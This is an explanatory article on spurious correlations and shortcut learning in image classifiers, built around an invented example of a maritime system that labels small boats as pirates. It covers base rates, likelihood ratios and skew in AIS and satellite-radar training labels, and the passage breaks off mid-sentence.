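# Spurious correlations in object classifiers: when a small vessel is taken for a pirate

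## How a classifier comes to rely on the wrong feature

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cow" and "camel" or "fishing boat" and "tanker". Developers collect pictures, label each one with the name of its class, and let an algorithm adjust the program until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes the rules for telling the classes apart. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which turn a grid of pixels into a score for each class using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

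Training finds whatever in the pictures goes with the labels, which need not be the thing the label names. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, grass is a good guide to the label "cow". A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and a class that holds in the training data but is absent or much weaker where people use the system. A *shortcut* is a spuriously correlated feature that a trained model relies on. A maritime system that took small boats for pirates could be using small size as a shortcut.

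The *class-defining feature* is what makes an object a member of its class, rather than something that only tends to appear with it. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) contains a test for this, which is to add the feature to a picture that lacks it and see whether the class label becomes correct. Adding a dog's face makes "dog" the right label, but adding grass does not.

Researchers use the word "spurious" in different ways. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found that very few of the machine-learning papers they read used that definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was one no human would use, or did social harm. For a classifier about to be deployed, failure on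 new data is the objection that matters, and a correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still hold on new data. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon drives both the height of the tides and the brightness of the night, so a bright night predicts a large tide quite reliably although it does not cause one.

### What standard training rewards

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, means fitting the model so that its average error over all the training examples is as small as possible. The algorithm searches for parameters θ that minimise

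L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n is the number of pictures, xᵢ is one picture, yᵢ its label, f_θ(xᵢ) the model's output, and ℓ the loss, a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. Nothing in the formula refers to animals or to grass. Any feature that brings the output closer to the label lowers L, whatever its connection with the class.

A hypothetical dataset contains 500 pictures of cows and 500 of camels, and 95 per cent of the pictures of each animal show it on its usual terrain.

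| | Grass background | Sand background |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | 475 pictures: the rule "grass means cow" is right | 25 pictures: the rule is wrong |
| **Camel** | 25 pictures: the rule is wrong | 475 pictures: the rule is right |

Each cell is a *group* of examples that share a class and a value of the suspect feature. A model that follows the grass rule gets 950 pictures right, so its *average accuracy* is 95 per cent. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure the skew by dividing the share of a class that has the feature by the share of the whole collection that has it. For cows and grass that is 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9. For cows and sand it is 0.1. A value of 1 means that the background carries no information about the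 animal.

A rule based on the animal's body would get all 1,000 pictures right, and an algorithm that minimises loss could in principle find it, but often does not. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model trained this way will favour the suspect feature when that feature correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn. The colour of the ground is a much simpler pattern than the outline of a cow seen from any side. Once the model has learned to use the colour, only the 50 exceptions are left to get right. Relative noise also matters, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field. If vegetation hides half the animals while the background is always in plain view, the background may be the better predictor in that collection.

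A large network can also memorise the exceptions individually. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) report results consistent with this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained a standard image network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures, under 1 per cent. The model's accuracy on the training pictures was 99.9 per cent even in its worst group. On new pictures, its accuracy was 94.8 per cent on average but 41.1 per cent in the worst group. So the model had fitted the rare training examples almost perfectly without learning a rule that worked on new pictures of similar people.

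Which features are easy to learn depends on the network. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted them by position, where a person would have used shape. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same pattern detectors all over the picture and largely discards position.

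### Why an ordinary test misses the fault

Developers normally shuffle their pictures, train on one part and test on the rest. Because the test pictures are new to the model, this catches a model that has merely memorised its training set, but it misses a shortcut, since shuffling gives both parts the same skew. In the invented collection, the test pictures would also be 95 per cent typical, and the grass rule would score about 95 per cent on them. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the same problem with their stars and moons, which could be sorted by outline, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three rules succeed on test pictures from the same source. Only pictures that differ systematically from the training set, with the shapes moved or resized, can show which rule a model has learned. Such a difference between the training data and the data met in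 use is called a *distribution shift*.

The field's stock illustration is a cow on a beach, and the evidence behind it is thinner than its fame suggests. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, put three photographs through a commercial tagging service. For a cow on a pasture the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one seaside photograph its top five tags included water and beach but no animal; for another they included "mammal" but not "cow". That is an anecdote, and nobody in the paper trained a cow classifier. (The camel belongs to later retellings.)

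Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from ten sites in the American Southwest. The photographs came from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. When tested on pictures taken at the same sites on other days, the classifier got 19.06 per cent wrong. At nine new sites in the same region, with the same species, it got 41.04 per cent wrong. Testing only at the familiar sites would have missed this increase in errors.

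It is less clear how much of the gap is due to background. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal reduced the errors to 8.14 per cent at familiar sites and 19.56 per cent at new ones, so the rate still more than doubled at new sites with most of the scenery gone. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change from site to site. The experiment shows that testing a classifier on pictures from the same source as its training pictures can greatly overstate its accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the classifier relied on the background. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the same pictures with photographs from the African savanna to test models across regions.

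A test set from the same source as the training set can reveal reliance on the wrong feature if someone breaks the score down by group. Sagawa and colleagues drew their test faces from the same collection as their training faces, and the breakdown still revealed the 41.1 per cent. But a breakdown requires group labels, which are annotations of which group each picture belongs to, so somebody must already suspect the feature. The test set must also contain exceptions to the correlation. The stars-and-moons pictures had none, so no breakdown of that test set would have exposed the rule.

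### Where the skew comes from

Sometimes the spurious correlation exists in the world itself. A *confounder* is a factor that influences both the feature and the label. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts* gives the example of birds: a waterbird's build leads it to live on water and also makes it a waterbird, so a watery background and the label go together without either causing the other. Cows and pasture are correlated in much the same way. Even a fair sample of the world's cows would contain this correlation, so taking more photographs at random would not weaken it.

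Selective collection can create a correlation that does not exist in the world, or strengthen one that does. The survey gives the hypothetical example of a collection in which every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. Less obvious forms of selection are common. Beery and colleagues note that photographers favour good light and centred subjects. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes radiology collections that lack geographic and racial variety because they come from one or a few locations. In a small collection, chance alone can produce a correlation.

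Even if the pictures are a fair sample, the people or programs that label them may apply different standards to different kinds of object. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), on medical imaging, calls this an annotation disparity. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of a language model that extracts disease labels from radiologists' reports better in some languages than in others.

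Researchers tested when labelling errors harm a classifier. In eleven pairings of a medical image collection with a patient attribute such as age or sex, they took one subgroup and relabelled a random quarter of its ill patients as healthy. They trained models on the corrupted labels and on the original ones, and tested both on clean data. Where a separate classifier could easily identify the subgroup from the image, the wrong labels reduced accuracy for that subgroup, and the drop was larger the easier the subgroup was to identify. Where the subgroup was hard to identify (a score below 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), they found no statistically significant drop. The model could not apply a separate rule to patients it could not distinguish, and the correct labels in the other subgroup mostly made up for the wrong ones.

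The source of the skew matters because a fix for one source may do nothing for another. Jones and Glocker argue that every method for reducing bias, and every metric for measuring it, depends on an assumption about how the skew arose, and that the data alone cannot show whether that assumption is right.

### What a shortcut is not

Errors from a shortcut fall on the same group every time, whereas random errors fall on all sorts of pictures and tend to decrease with more data. Jones and Glocker point out that a model can carry the bias while making no mistakes on data from its own source. More of the same data does not reliably help. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, a half and all of their pictures per site, accuracy on cropped animals at new sites rose only from 80.6 to 83.0 to 83.4 per cent.

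Shortcuts differ from deliberate attacks on a classifier, though the two overlap. In an adversarial example, someone changes the pixels of a picture, often too slightly for the eye to notice, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. In a backdoor attack, someone adds marked pictures to the training set, and the mark later makes the classifier output whatever class the attacker chose. A shortcut can cause errors without an attacker, as when a classifier fails to recognize a cow in an ordinary photo taken on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats a backdoor mark as a spurious correlation that an attacker has added on purpose.

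A feature that is real evidence but not enough by itself is the hardest to tell from a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) sorts features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing only that feature would change the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. The paper's examples come from text. In a film review, the director's name scores low on both, and a model should ignore it. The word "not" can be necessary for a label without being sufficient. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that the differential compounds to a hefty sum, and deleting "not" removes the contradiction, but many sentences contain "not" and contradict nothing. A model should use the word together with its context.

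The same problem occurs with images. Geirhos and colleagues show a cat whose fur has the texture of elephant skin, which standard networks label an elephant. Skin texture is a good clue to elephants, but it isn't enough on its own to identify one. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance, so a de-biasing method aimed at a supposed shortcut can remove evidence the model needs.

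A drop in accuracy on new data can suggest that a classifier relies on the wrong feature. To confirm it, an investigator has to identify the feature and show that the model's answers change with it while the rest of the picture stays the same. After a correction, the investigator has to repeat the test and show that the answers no longer change with the feature. A higher average score is not enough, because the new test pictures may simply be easier.

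## Small boats and piracy: a worked example

The vessels, pictures and counts in this example are invented. They show how a maritime classifier could learn to label small boats as pirates, and which fixes would help.

Suppose a navy wants a camera system that sorts vessels into "pirate" and "benign". "Pirate" is a *threat category*, an output class that marks an object as dangerous or hostile. The developers collect 1,000 pictures of each class. Most of the pirate pictures show skiffs, which are small open motorboats, and most of the benign pictures show merchant ships. Boarding gear, such as a ladder or a hooked pole, is visible in 40 per cent of the pirate pictures and 1 per cent of the benign ones. Within each class, it is visible equally often on small and large vessels. All the labels are correct, although real maritime labels may not be.

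| | Small, gear visible | Small, no gear visible | Large, gear visible | Large, no gear visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pirate** | 380 | 570 | 20 | 30 |
| **Benign** | 1 | 99 | 9 | 891 |

The rule "small means pirate" gets 950 pirates and 900 benign vessels right, or 92.5 per cent of the 2,000 pictures. The rule "gear means pirate" gets 400 pirates and 990 benign vessels right, or 69.5 per cent. Yet gear is the better cue when it is visible, because it is 40 times as common among the pirates as among the benign vessels, while small size is only 9.5 times as common. The gear rule scores worse because 600 of the pirate pictures don't show any gear.

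### The first training step

A logistic model is about the simplest model that can weigh two cues against each other. It multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results:

s = w_size · x_size + w_gear · x_gear

Here x_size is +1 for a small vessel and −1 for a large one, and x_gear is +1 if gear is visible and −1 if not. The label y is +1 for a pirate and −1 for a benign vessel. A positive score s means "pirate". The loss on one picture is

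ℓ = log(1 + e^(−y·s))

which is small when s has the same sign as y and grows when it doesn't. Training by gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the average loss. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight w_j is −y·x_j / (1 + e^(y·s)). At the start s is zero, so the denominator is 2, and the first step sets

w_j = (η/2) · average of (y · x_j)

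where η is the step size. The product y·x_j is +1 when the cue agrees with the label and −1 when it disagrees. Its average is therefore the share of pictures where the cue is right minus the share where it is wrong. For size that is 0.925 − 0.075 = 0.85. For gear it is 0.695 − 0.305 = 0.39. Size gets 0.85/0.39, or about 2.2 times, the weight of gear.

After this one step the model gives the same answers as the size rule, because the weight on size is larger than the weight on the ladder and so always determines the sign of the score. A large vessel with a ladder over its side scores in proportion to −0.85 + 0.39, which is negative, so the model labels it "benign".

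More training narrows the gap but does not close it. If the model also has a constant term, the weights that minimise the loss on this table are 2.57 for size and 2.09 for gear. The finished model labels every small boat a pirate, along with every large vessel with visible gear. It classifies 93.05 per cent of the pictures correctly, barely more than size alone, and no other rule based on these two cues would do better on this collection. However, it misclassifies all 100 benign small boats, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

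### Whether the early lead lasts

Each cue in the invented model is exactly +1 or −1. In an image, the hull may fill much of the frame while a ladder covers only a few pixels, so a network that works from pixels may get a much weaker signal from the gear. If the gear cue had a tenth of the strength (±0.1 instead of ±1), the first step would give it a tenth of the weight, and the model would then multiply that weight by an input a tenth as large. Gear would contribute a hundredth as much to the score, and size would outweigh it by 218 to 1.

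*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls these two properties of a feature its predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). In experiments on artificial datasets where one feature was more available and another more predictive, linear models were relatively unbiased between the two, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to bias the model towards the more available one. In the invented pictures, size is both more predictive and more available, so even a model without this bias would rely on it more.

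A model can rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a linear model trained on 1,000 examples that contained both a shortcut and a feature that always matched the label. After 50,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the test data was still no better than chance. The model had used the shortcut for the typical examples and memorised the rest. This seems to contradict the finding that linear models are relatively unbiased. The result probably differs because the shortcut's signal was scaled up tenfold and each example had 300 inputs, which gave the model plenty of capacity to memorise.

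*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a simplified network learns the spurious feature first:

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

The two βs are the strengths of the spurious feature and the core feature (the one that should decide the label), and α is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. When α is 0.925, the bracket is 0.85, as in the first training step. Size would therefore lead even against a core feature that always agreed with the label, if size's signal were about 1.18 times as strong.

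Theoretical and experimental results differ somewhat on what happens later in training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network whose true task requires combining two inputs, neither informative alone, while a third input offers an easy correlation. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, the easy feature eventually suppresses the true one. The proof that it must dominate covers only the strongest possible correlation, whereas the invented pictures have 150 exceptions. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD with Adam, a widely used alternative, on a synthetic task. Both picked up the spurious feature early. SGD kept it while gradually learning some of the core feature, whereas Adam soon dropped it and learned the core feature instead. A developer therefore can't infer from the first step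 alone what the finished model will rely on.

On the invented pictures, though, no training algorithm could get the benign small boats right by fitting the data better, because the best available fit misclassifies them. The developers would have to change the training objective, for instance by giving the rare groups more weight.

### The same rule on a busy coast

The navy now points the camera at a coast where 100,000 vessels pass. Twenty of them are pirate vessels, and 19 of those are small. Of the 99,980 benign vessels, 80 per cent are small.

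| | Small: alarm | Large: no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Pirate** | 19 | 1 |
| **Benign** | 79,984 | 19,996 |

The rule "small means pirate" raises 80,003 alarms, of which 19 (0.024 per cent) are correct. Its accuracy is 20 per cent, down from 92.5 per cent in training. The rule still catches 95 per cent of the pirates, as it did in training, but 80 per cent of the benign vessels on the water are small, compared with 10 per cent in the training pictures.

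Accuracy is a poor measure here because a system that never raised an alarm would classify 99.98 per cent of the vessels correctly and miss every pirate.

The invented coast is plausible. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) uses a week of records covering 30,053 vessels off the coast of the United States. The records come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio signal by which ships report their identity, type and position. Class B transponders, the simpler kind that smaller craft tend to use, accounted for 59.1 per cent of the traffic. Small craft don't have to carry a transponder, so their real share was probably higher.

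Twenty pirates in 100,000 vessels is more likely too high than too low. The International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from ships, counted 51 incidents of piracy and armed robbery worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Piracy in 2026 Fell to 1992 Levels Despite Somalia-Yemen Surge* (2026). Incidents are not a count of pirate boats, and crews don't report every attack, but comparing 51 incidents with the 30,053 vessels in one week off one country gives a rough idea of how rare pirates are.

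### Two separate faults

The 80,003 alarms have two causes, and repairing one leaves the other in place.

The first is the *base rate*, which is how common a class is among everything the system will see. Pirates make up half of the training pictures and 0.02 per cent of the coastal traffic. The second is the *likelihood ratio* of the cue, which is the share of pirates that show it divided by the share of benign vessels that show it. Bayes' rule combines the two:

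odds of piracy given the cue = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

In the training pictures the base-rate odds are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio of small size is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. The odds that a small boat is a pirate are therefore 9.5 to 1, a probability of 90.5 per cent. On the coast the base-rate odds are 20 to 99,980, or about 0.0002, and the likelihood ratio drops to 0.95/0.80 = 1.19. Multiplying the two gives the same 0.024 per cent found by counting.

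Suppose an analyst corrects the score only for the low base rate of piracy. The odds become 0.0002 × 9.5 = 0.0019, which gives a small boat a 0.19 per cent chance of being a pirate. Though small, this figure is eight times too high, because the calculation still uses the likelihood ratio from the training pictures.

Correcting only the likelihood ratio is also not enough. With the training set's base rate, any small boat would have a 54 per cent probability of being a pirate, and the rule would still flag them all.

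Correcting for the base rate also can't change the order in which the system ranks vessels, because it multiplies every vessel's odds by the same number. The next table compares the output of the fully trained model, which uses both cues, with the true figures on the coast. The table assumes that gear is visible on the coast as often as it was in the pictures.

| Vessel | Model's output | After correcting the base rate | True probability on the coast |
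|---|---|---|---|
| Small, gear visible | 99.7% | 7.1% | 0.94% |
| Small, no gear visible | 85.2% | 0.115% | 0.014% |
| Large, gear visible | 69.0% | 0.044% | 0.20% |
| Large, no gear visible | 3.3% | 0.0007% | 0.003% |

The corrected model assigns a higher probability of piracy to a small boat with nothing suspicious aboard than to a large vessel with visible boarding gear, although the large vessel is about fourteen times as likely to be a pirate. If patrols investigated every vessel the model rated above 0.1 per cent, they would investigate all 80,003 small boats and none of the 200 or so large vessels with visible gear.

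### What the better cue can do

The developers might remove the shortcut by dropping size from the model and keeping only gear. On the coast, gear would be visible on 8 of the 20 pirates and about 1,000 of the benign vessels, so one alarm in 126 would be correct, a large improvement on one in 4,211. But more than 99 per cent of the alarms would still be false, because the base rate of pirates is as low as before, and the model would miss 12 pirates.

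For half the alarms to be correct, a cue would need a likelihood ratio of about 5,000. Gear visible on 40 per cent of pirate vessels would reach that ratio only if it were visible on no more than about one benign vessel in 12,500. Adding a second cue, as strong as gear and independent of it, would bring the combined ratio to 1,600, which is still too low.

In practice, observers combine many cues. UKMTO's *Annex C*, guidance from the United Kingdom's reporting centre for merchant ships, lists twenty signs of suspicious activity, including ladders and climbing hooks, large amounts of fuel, too many crew for the size of the vessel, covered windows and a missing flag. Several of these would tend to occur together, so an observer couldn't simply multiply their ratios. The list doesn't include small boats as such, but it does include "small boats operating at high speed" and "skiffs operating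 far from the coast".

Whether one correct alarm in 126 is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. That rate may be acceptable if someone checks the vessel through binoculars, but not if someone opens fire. Guards have shot fishermen they mistook for pirates.

### Is size a spurious feature here?

One view is that a vessel's small size is good evidence of piracy, because pirates do use small craft. Those based in the Niger Delta have typically worked from skiffs with up to ten people aboard, according to the shipowners' association BIMCO (2025). BIMCO's *BMP Maritime Security* (2026), the industry's guidance for ships' crews, says pirates use various kinds of boat, including small, fast skiffs and the larger motherships that extend their range.

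The strongest official statement of the link is in a United States Navy patent. Hansen, Hodyss and colleagues (2014), in *Method for Predicting Pirate Attack Risk in a Geographical Area*, write that "pirates tend to operate in small vessels" and are therefore particularly vulnerable to bad weather. Their method simulates thousands of pirate voyages. Each simulated crew leaves its base, travels to a hunting area, searches for a target and returns, while forecast winds, waves and currents push its boat about or make it turn back. The program counts how many simulated pirates are in each square of a map in each 12-hour period, up to three days ahead. It then calculates

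p_attack = p_pirate × p_shipping × p_environment

that is, the probability that a pirate is present, times the probability that a vulnerable ship is present, times the probability that conditions permit an attack. There is some evidence for the weather part of this. The Naval Research Laboratory (2011) compared past attacks with what one would expect if the environment made no difference, and found that waves had the largest effect on pirate activity and winds a small one.

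The patent does use the fact that pirates favour small boats, but the inference is from "pirate" to "small". Any pirates in the area are probably in skiffs, which can't operate in heavy seas. A classifier that labels small boats as pirates makes the opposite inference. On the invented coast, a pirate has a 95 per cent probability of being in a small boat, but a small boat has a 0.024 per cent probability of being a pirate. The patent's method doesn't classify individual boats, and Hansen and colleagues allow for larger pirate ships that can stand rougher weather. The distinction is easy to lose, as when The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Models Piracy* introduced the same work as a way of "identifying pirate ships before they strike".

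The other view is that size should carry no weight in a threat label, because it has nothing to do with what makes a vessel a pirate. The law supports this view. Article 103, as set out in *Provisions of United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1997), defines a pirate ship by its use. A ship qualifies if the people in control of it intend to commit piracy with it, or if they have already done so and still control it. Under this definition, neither small size nor boarding gear, such as a ladder, makes a vessel a pirate ship. A picture of a vessel therefore can't show the class-defining feature, except perhaps when it shows an attack in progress.

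A dhow (a traditional wooden trading or fishing vessel) can look the same before and after pirates hijack it, so its appearance may reveal little about whether pirates control it. BIMCO's *Emboldened Somali pirates pose a growing threat* (2025) reports that pirates off Somalia attacked a tanker in November 2025, apparently from a converted fishing vessel, and that three days later a group with a hijacked dhow went after another tanker. MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026) describes the hijacking of fishing vessels for use as motherships as a continuing pattern.

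Part of the disagreement is about what "shortcut" means. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut only relative to another feature. The model wrongly relies more on the shortcut than on the other feature, and this shows on examples where the two conflict. By that definition, a vessel's size can be a shortcut relative to boarding gear and still be of some use in identifying pirates.

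The weight given to a vessel's size should depend on its likelihood ratio in the waters where the system operates. On the invented coast that ratio is 1.19, so small size is almost no evidence of piracy. Far out at sea the ratio could be much higher. If only 2 per cent of benign vessels there were small, it would be 47.5, and UKMTO's entry about skiffs far from the coast makes sense on those grounds. No single weight is therefore correct for a model trained for all waters.

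A boat's size is visible from further away than its gear. BIMCO's guidance warns that the nature of an attack may not become apparent until the attacking vessel is close, and a boat at 25 knots covers the last nautical mile in about two and a half minutes. A navy that waits until it sees ladders may therefore act too late. This is a reason to look more closely at small boats, but a ratio of 1.19 is still not grounds for calling one a pirate.

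On the busy coast, the navy would investigate about 1,008 vessels and find 8 pirates if it used gear alone. If it investigated only small boats with gear, it would stop about 807 and find 7.6 on average. Using size would save some 200 inspections but miss pirates in larger vessels, such as the hijacked fishing boats off Somalia. Leaving size out therefore does little harm when labelling single vessels near a busy coast, but a forecast of where skiffs can operate in tomorrow's weather has to include it.

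### The nearest real systems

No one appears to have published an account of a real classifier that learned to treat small boats as pirates. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the commercial camera systems that classify approaching vessels are proprietary. Reifschneider had to train open-source detectors as stand-ins for them.

Those stand-ins are the published detectors most similar to the invented system. They work from the shore, and their hostile class is for uncrewed attack boats rather than pirates. Only 261 of the 25,262 images showed such boats, and those images came from public web pages and video frames. The detectors found undisguised attack boats 91 to 96 per cent of the time and classified them correctly 84 to 96 per cent of the time. These figures don't show whether the detectors rely on size or on some peculiarity of the web images. The attacks that Reifschneider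 ran on the cameras concerned hostile boats that escape detection or pass as benign, which is the reverse of mistaking a harmless boat for a hostile one.

To catch disguised boats, Reifschneider adds a check on movement. The camera assigns a class, such as "recreational", and the program compares the vessel's track with the way ordinary vessels of that class move. It flags the vessel if it is unusually fast for its class or is closing on the protected site unusually quickly. The vessel's appearance determines which movements count as normal, but is not itself treated as a sign of hostility. *Evaluating Neural Networks for Early Maritime Threat Detection* (2024) goes further and classifies boats by their trajectories, without using their appearance.

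Judging vessels by their movement still causes some false alarms about small craft. When Reifschneider tested the check on recorded traffic not used to tune it, it flagged 4.9 per cent of all benign encounters and 12.3 per cent of those with recreational craft. If the overall rate applied per vessel on the invented coast, the check would raise about 4,900 false alarms. Even if it also flagged all 20 pirates, only 0.4 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

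## Where maritime training labels come from

On the invented coast, small benign vessels outnumbered large ones by 4 to 1, but in the training pictures large ones outnumbered small ones by 9 to 1. A large benign vessel was therefore 36 times as likely as a small one to be included. Several steps in collecting maritime data favour large ships, and their effects multiply, so no single step has to cause the whole skew.

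### Labels from ships' own broadcasts

An inexpensive way to label a picture of a ship is to match it to the ship's AIS signal, which gives the ship's type and dimensions. Small craft often have no signal to match. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. The convention lets each government decide how far the rule applies to fishing vessels, and some governments also require AIS on smaller craft. An open skiff is far below either tonnage threshold, so its owner often doesn't have to carry a transponder.

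The effect of a missing signal on the training set depends on the labelling software. *Maritime Mysteries*, by Chadda, Gogia and colleagues, describes a buoy that records underwater sound and labels the recordings automatically from AIS. It was built at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. Some ships had misconfigured transmitters. Two apparently identical vessels, the Bob and the Doug, were broadcasting their types as "Tug" and "Cargo". Some messages reached the buoy damaged, and the software discarded them, which made the decoding errors hard to diagnose. Other messages never arrived. When the buoy received no message, the software labelled the recording as background noise, even if a ship was passing.

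A boat that never transmits has the same effect as a missed message. If developers labelled camera pictures by the same rule, a picture of a fishing skiff without AIS would enter the training set labelled as empty sea. Chadda and colleagues corrected their ship types by looking up each vessel's identity number in an outside register that included photographs. This helps when a vessel transmits the wrong type, but not when it transmits nothing, because there is no identity number to look up.

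Even among vessels that do transmit, some types are scarce. Nielsen (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Vessel Types in Straits Using AIS Tracks*, extracted 999 cargo-ship tracks but only 60 fishing-vessel tracks from eight days of signals collected in the Baltic around Bornholm. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning*, reviewed 49 studies and found that cargo ships also dominate radar image datasets, which makes cargo ships easier to classify than rarer types. The survey describes matching radar images to AIS as inherently unreliable, because ships fail to transmit or send inconsistent messages.

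AIS has no ship type for "pirate". Developers who label benign vessels from AIS must therefore get their threat class from somewhere else, such as patrol footage, news pictures or staged attacks. The two classes then differ in camera, place and labelling method as well as in what the vessels are doing.

### Vessels that satellites find without AIS

Satellite radar can detect some of the ships that AIS misses. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, applied it to five years of images covering more than 15 per cent of the ocean. Their detector looks for pixels much brighter than the water around them. It flags a pixel when

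x > μ + n·σ

where x is the pixel's brightness, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrounding sea, and n is a threshold that they set between 14 and 24 depending on the satellite and the period. They then compared the detections with 53 billion AIS positions. They estimate that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels do not appear in public tracking data, against 21 to 30 per cent of other vessels.

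The word "industrial" is important because the detector misses many small vessels. The images have a resolution of about 20 metres, and the detector finds about 60 per cent of vessels 15 to 20 metres long, 80 per cent of those between 25 and 50 metres, and over 95 per cent of longer ones. The detection rate also falls when vessels are less than a kilometre apart. Most open skiffs are shorter than 15 metres, so such a satellite collection could contain many "small" vessels but hardly any of the boats relevant to piracy.

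These figures give a rough idea of how much skew AIS labelling could introduce. About a quarter of the fishing vessels had a public AIS identity, compared with about three quarters of the other vessels, a threefold difference. If small and large benign vessels on the invented coast differed by the same factor, labelling only the tracked ones would reduce the share of small vessels from 80 to 57 per cent, still far above the 10 per cent in the training set. The factor for skiffs is probably much larger, but the study has no figures for them.

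#### Inferring a vessel's type from its surroundings

A vessel that covers one or two radar pixels shows little of its shape. To separate fishing from non-fishing vessels, Paolo and colleagues gave a neural network the vessel's estimated length and eleven maps of the surrounding 100 by 100 kilometres, but not the radar image of the vessel itself. The maps include water depth, distance from port, temperature, chlorophyll, and the number and length of other vessels that use the area.

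This design is sensible for mapping fishing, and the network classified 90.5 per cent of its test examples correctly. The researchers kept training and test areas apart, so it could not score well by memorising places. But the map's main purpose is to show vessels without AIS identities, and all the labels came from vessels with them, so the test can't show whether untracked fishing vessels keep to the same waters as tracked ones. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (2022) provides some evidence that they do. It found similar spatial distributions for broadcasting and non-broadcasting vessels in two study regions, in the Pacific and Indian Oceans. Those were mostly long-distance fleets in open water, though, and a busy coast might be different.

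The result also depends on an assumed base rate. Calibrated on a test set with two fishing vessels for each non-fishing vessel, the network classified 77 per cent of the untracked vessels as fishing. With the ratio reversed, it classified 63 per cent as fishing. A 14-point range is tolerable in a global estimate, but it would matter a good deal to the crew of a single boat.

#### The xView3 dataset

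Developers can train their own radar models on a public collection, *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which has 243,018 labelled objects in 991 radar images. The labelling combined AIS matches with the judgement of human analysts, because AIS alone would have left out vessels that weren't broadcasting. The main training portion, however, contains only automated labels. People often can't tell a fishing vessel from another vessel in these images, so the fishing labels come from AIS records and from a program that recognises fishing by a ship's movements.

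The researchers chose European waters partly because so many vessels there broadcast AIS, and West African waters partly because illegal fishing is common there. Both choices make sense, but together they make the availability of labels vary by region. The distortion can be large. From AIS records alone, Europe and Asia appear to have similar amounts of fishing, but the 2024 satellite map places 70 per cent of detected fishing vessels in Asia.

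More than 2,000 people entered a competition to build models from xView3. The winning model scored 0.77 for detecting objects overall and 0.53 within two kilometres of the shore, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false detections. All the models performed poorly near the shoreline, where small craft tend to be. Later systems reuse the labels. *FAD-SAR* (2024), for example, trains a fishing-vessel detector on xView3.

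### Why silence is weak evidence of crime

In the dataset paper, Paolo and colleagues call vessel size "key to discriminating IUU fishing activity", where IUU stands for illegal, unreported and unregulated. They reason that most fishing vessels missing from AIS are small compared with the cargo and passenger ships that broadcast. Of the published statements about real maritime data, this comes closest to "small means pirate". The dataset labels objects as vessels or fixed structures, and as fishing or not fishing, but it has no label for illegality. A developer who treated small fishing vessels that don't broadcast on AIS as illegal would be making an inference that the labels don't support.

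Much illegal fishing does involve vessels that don't broadcast. The reverse inference is weak for the same reason that it was weak for skiffs and pirates. By Bayes' rule,

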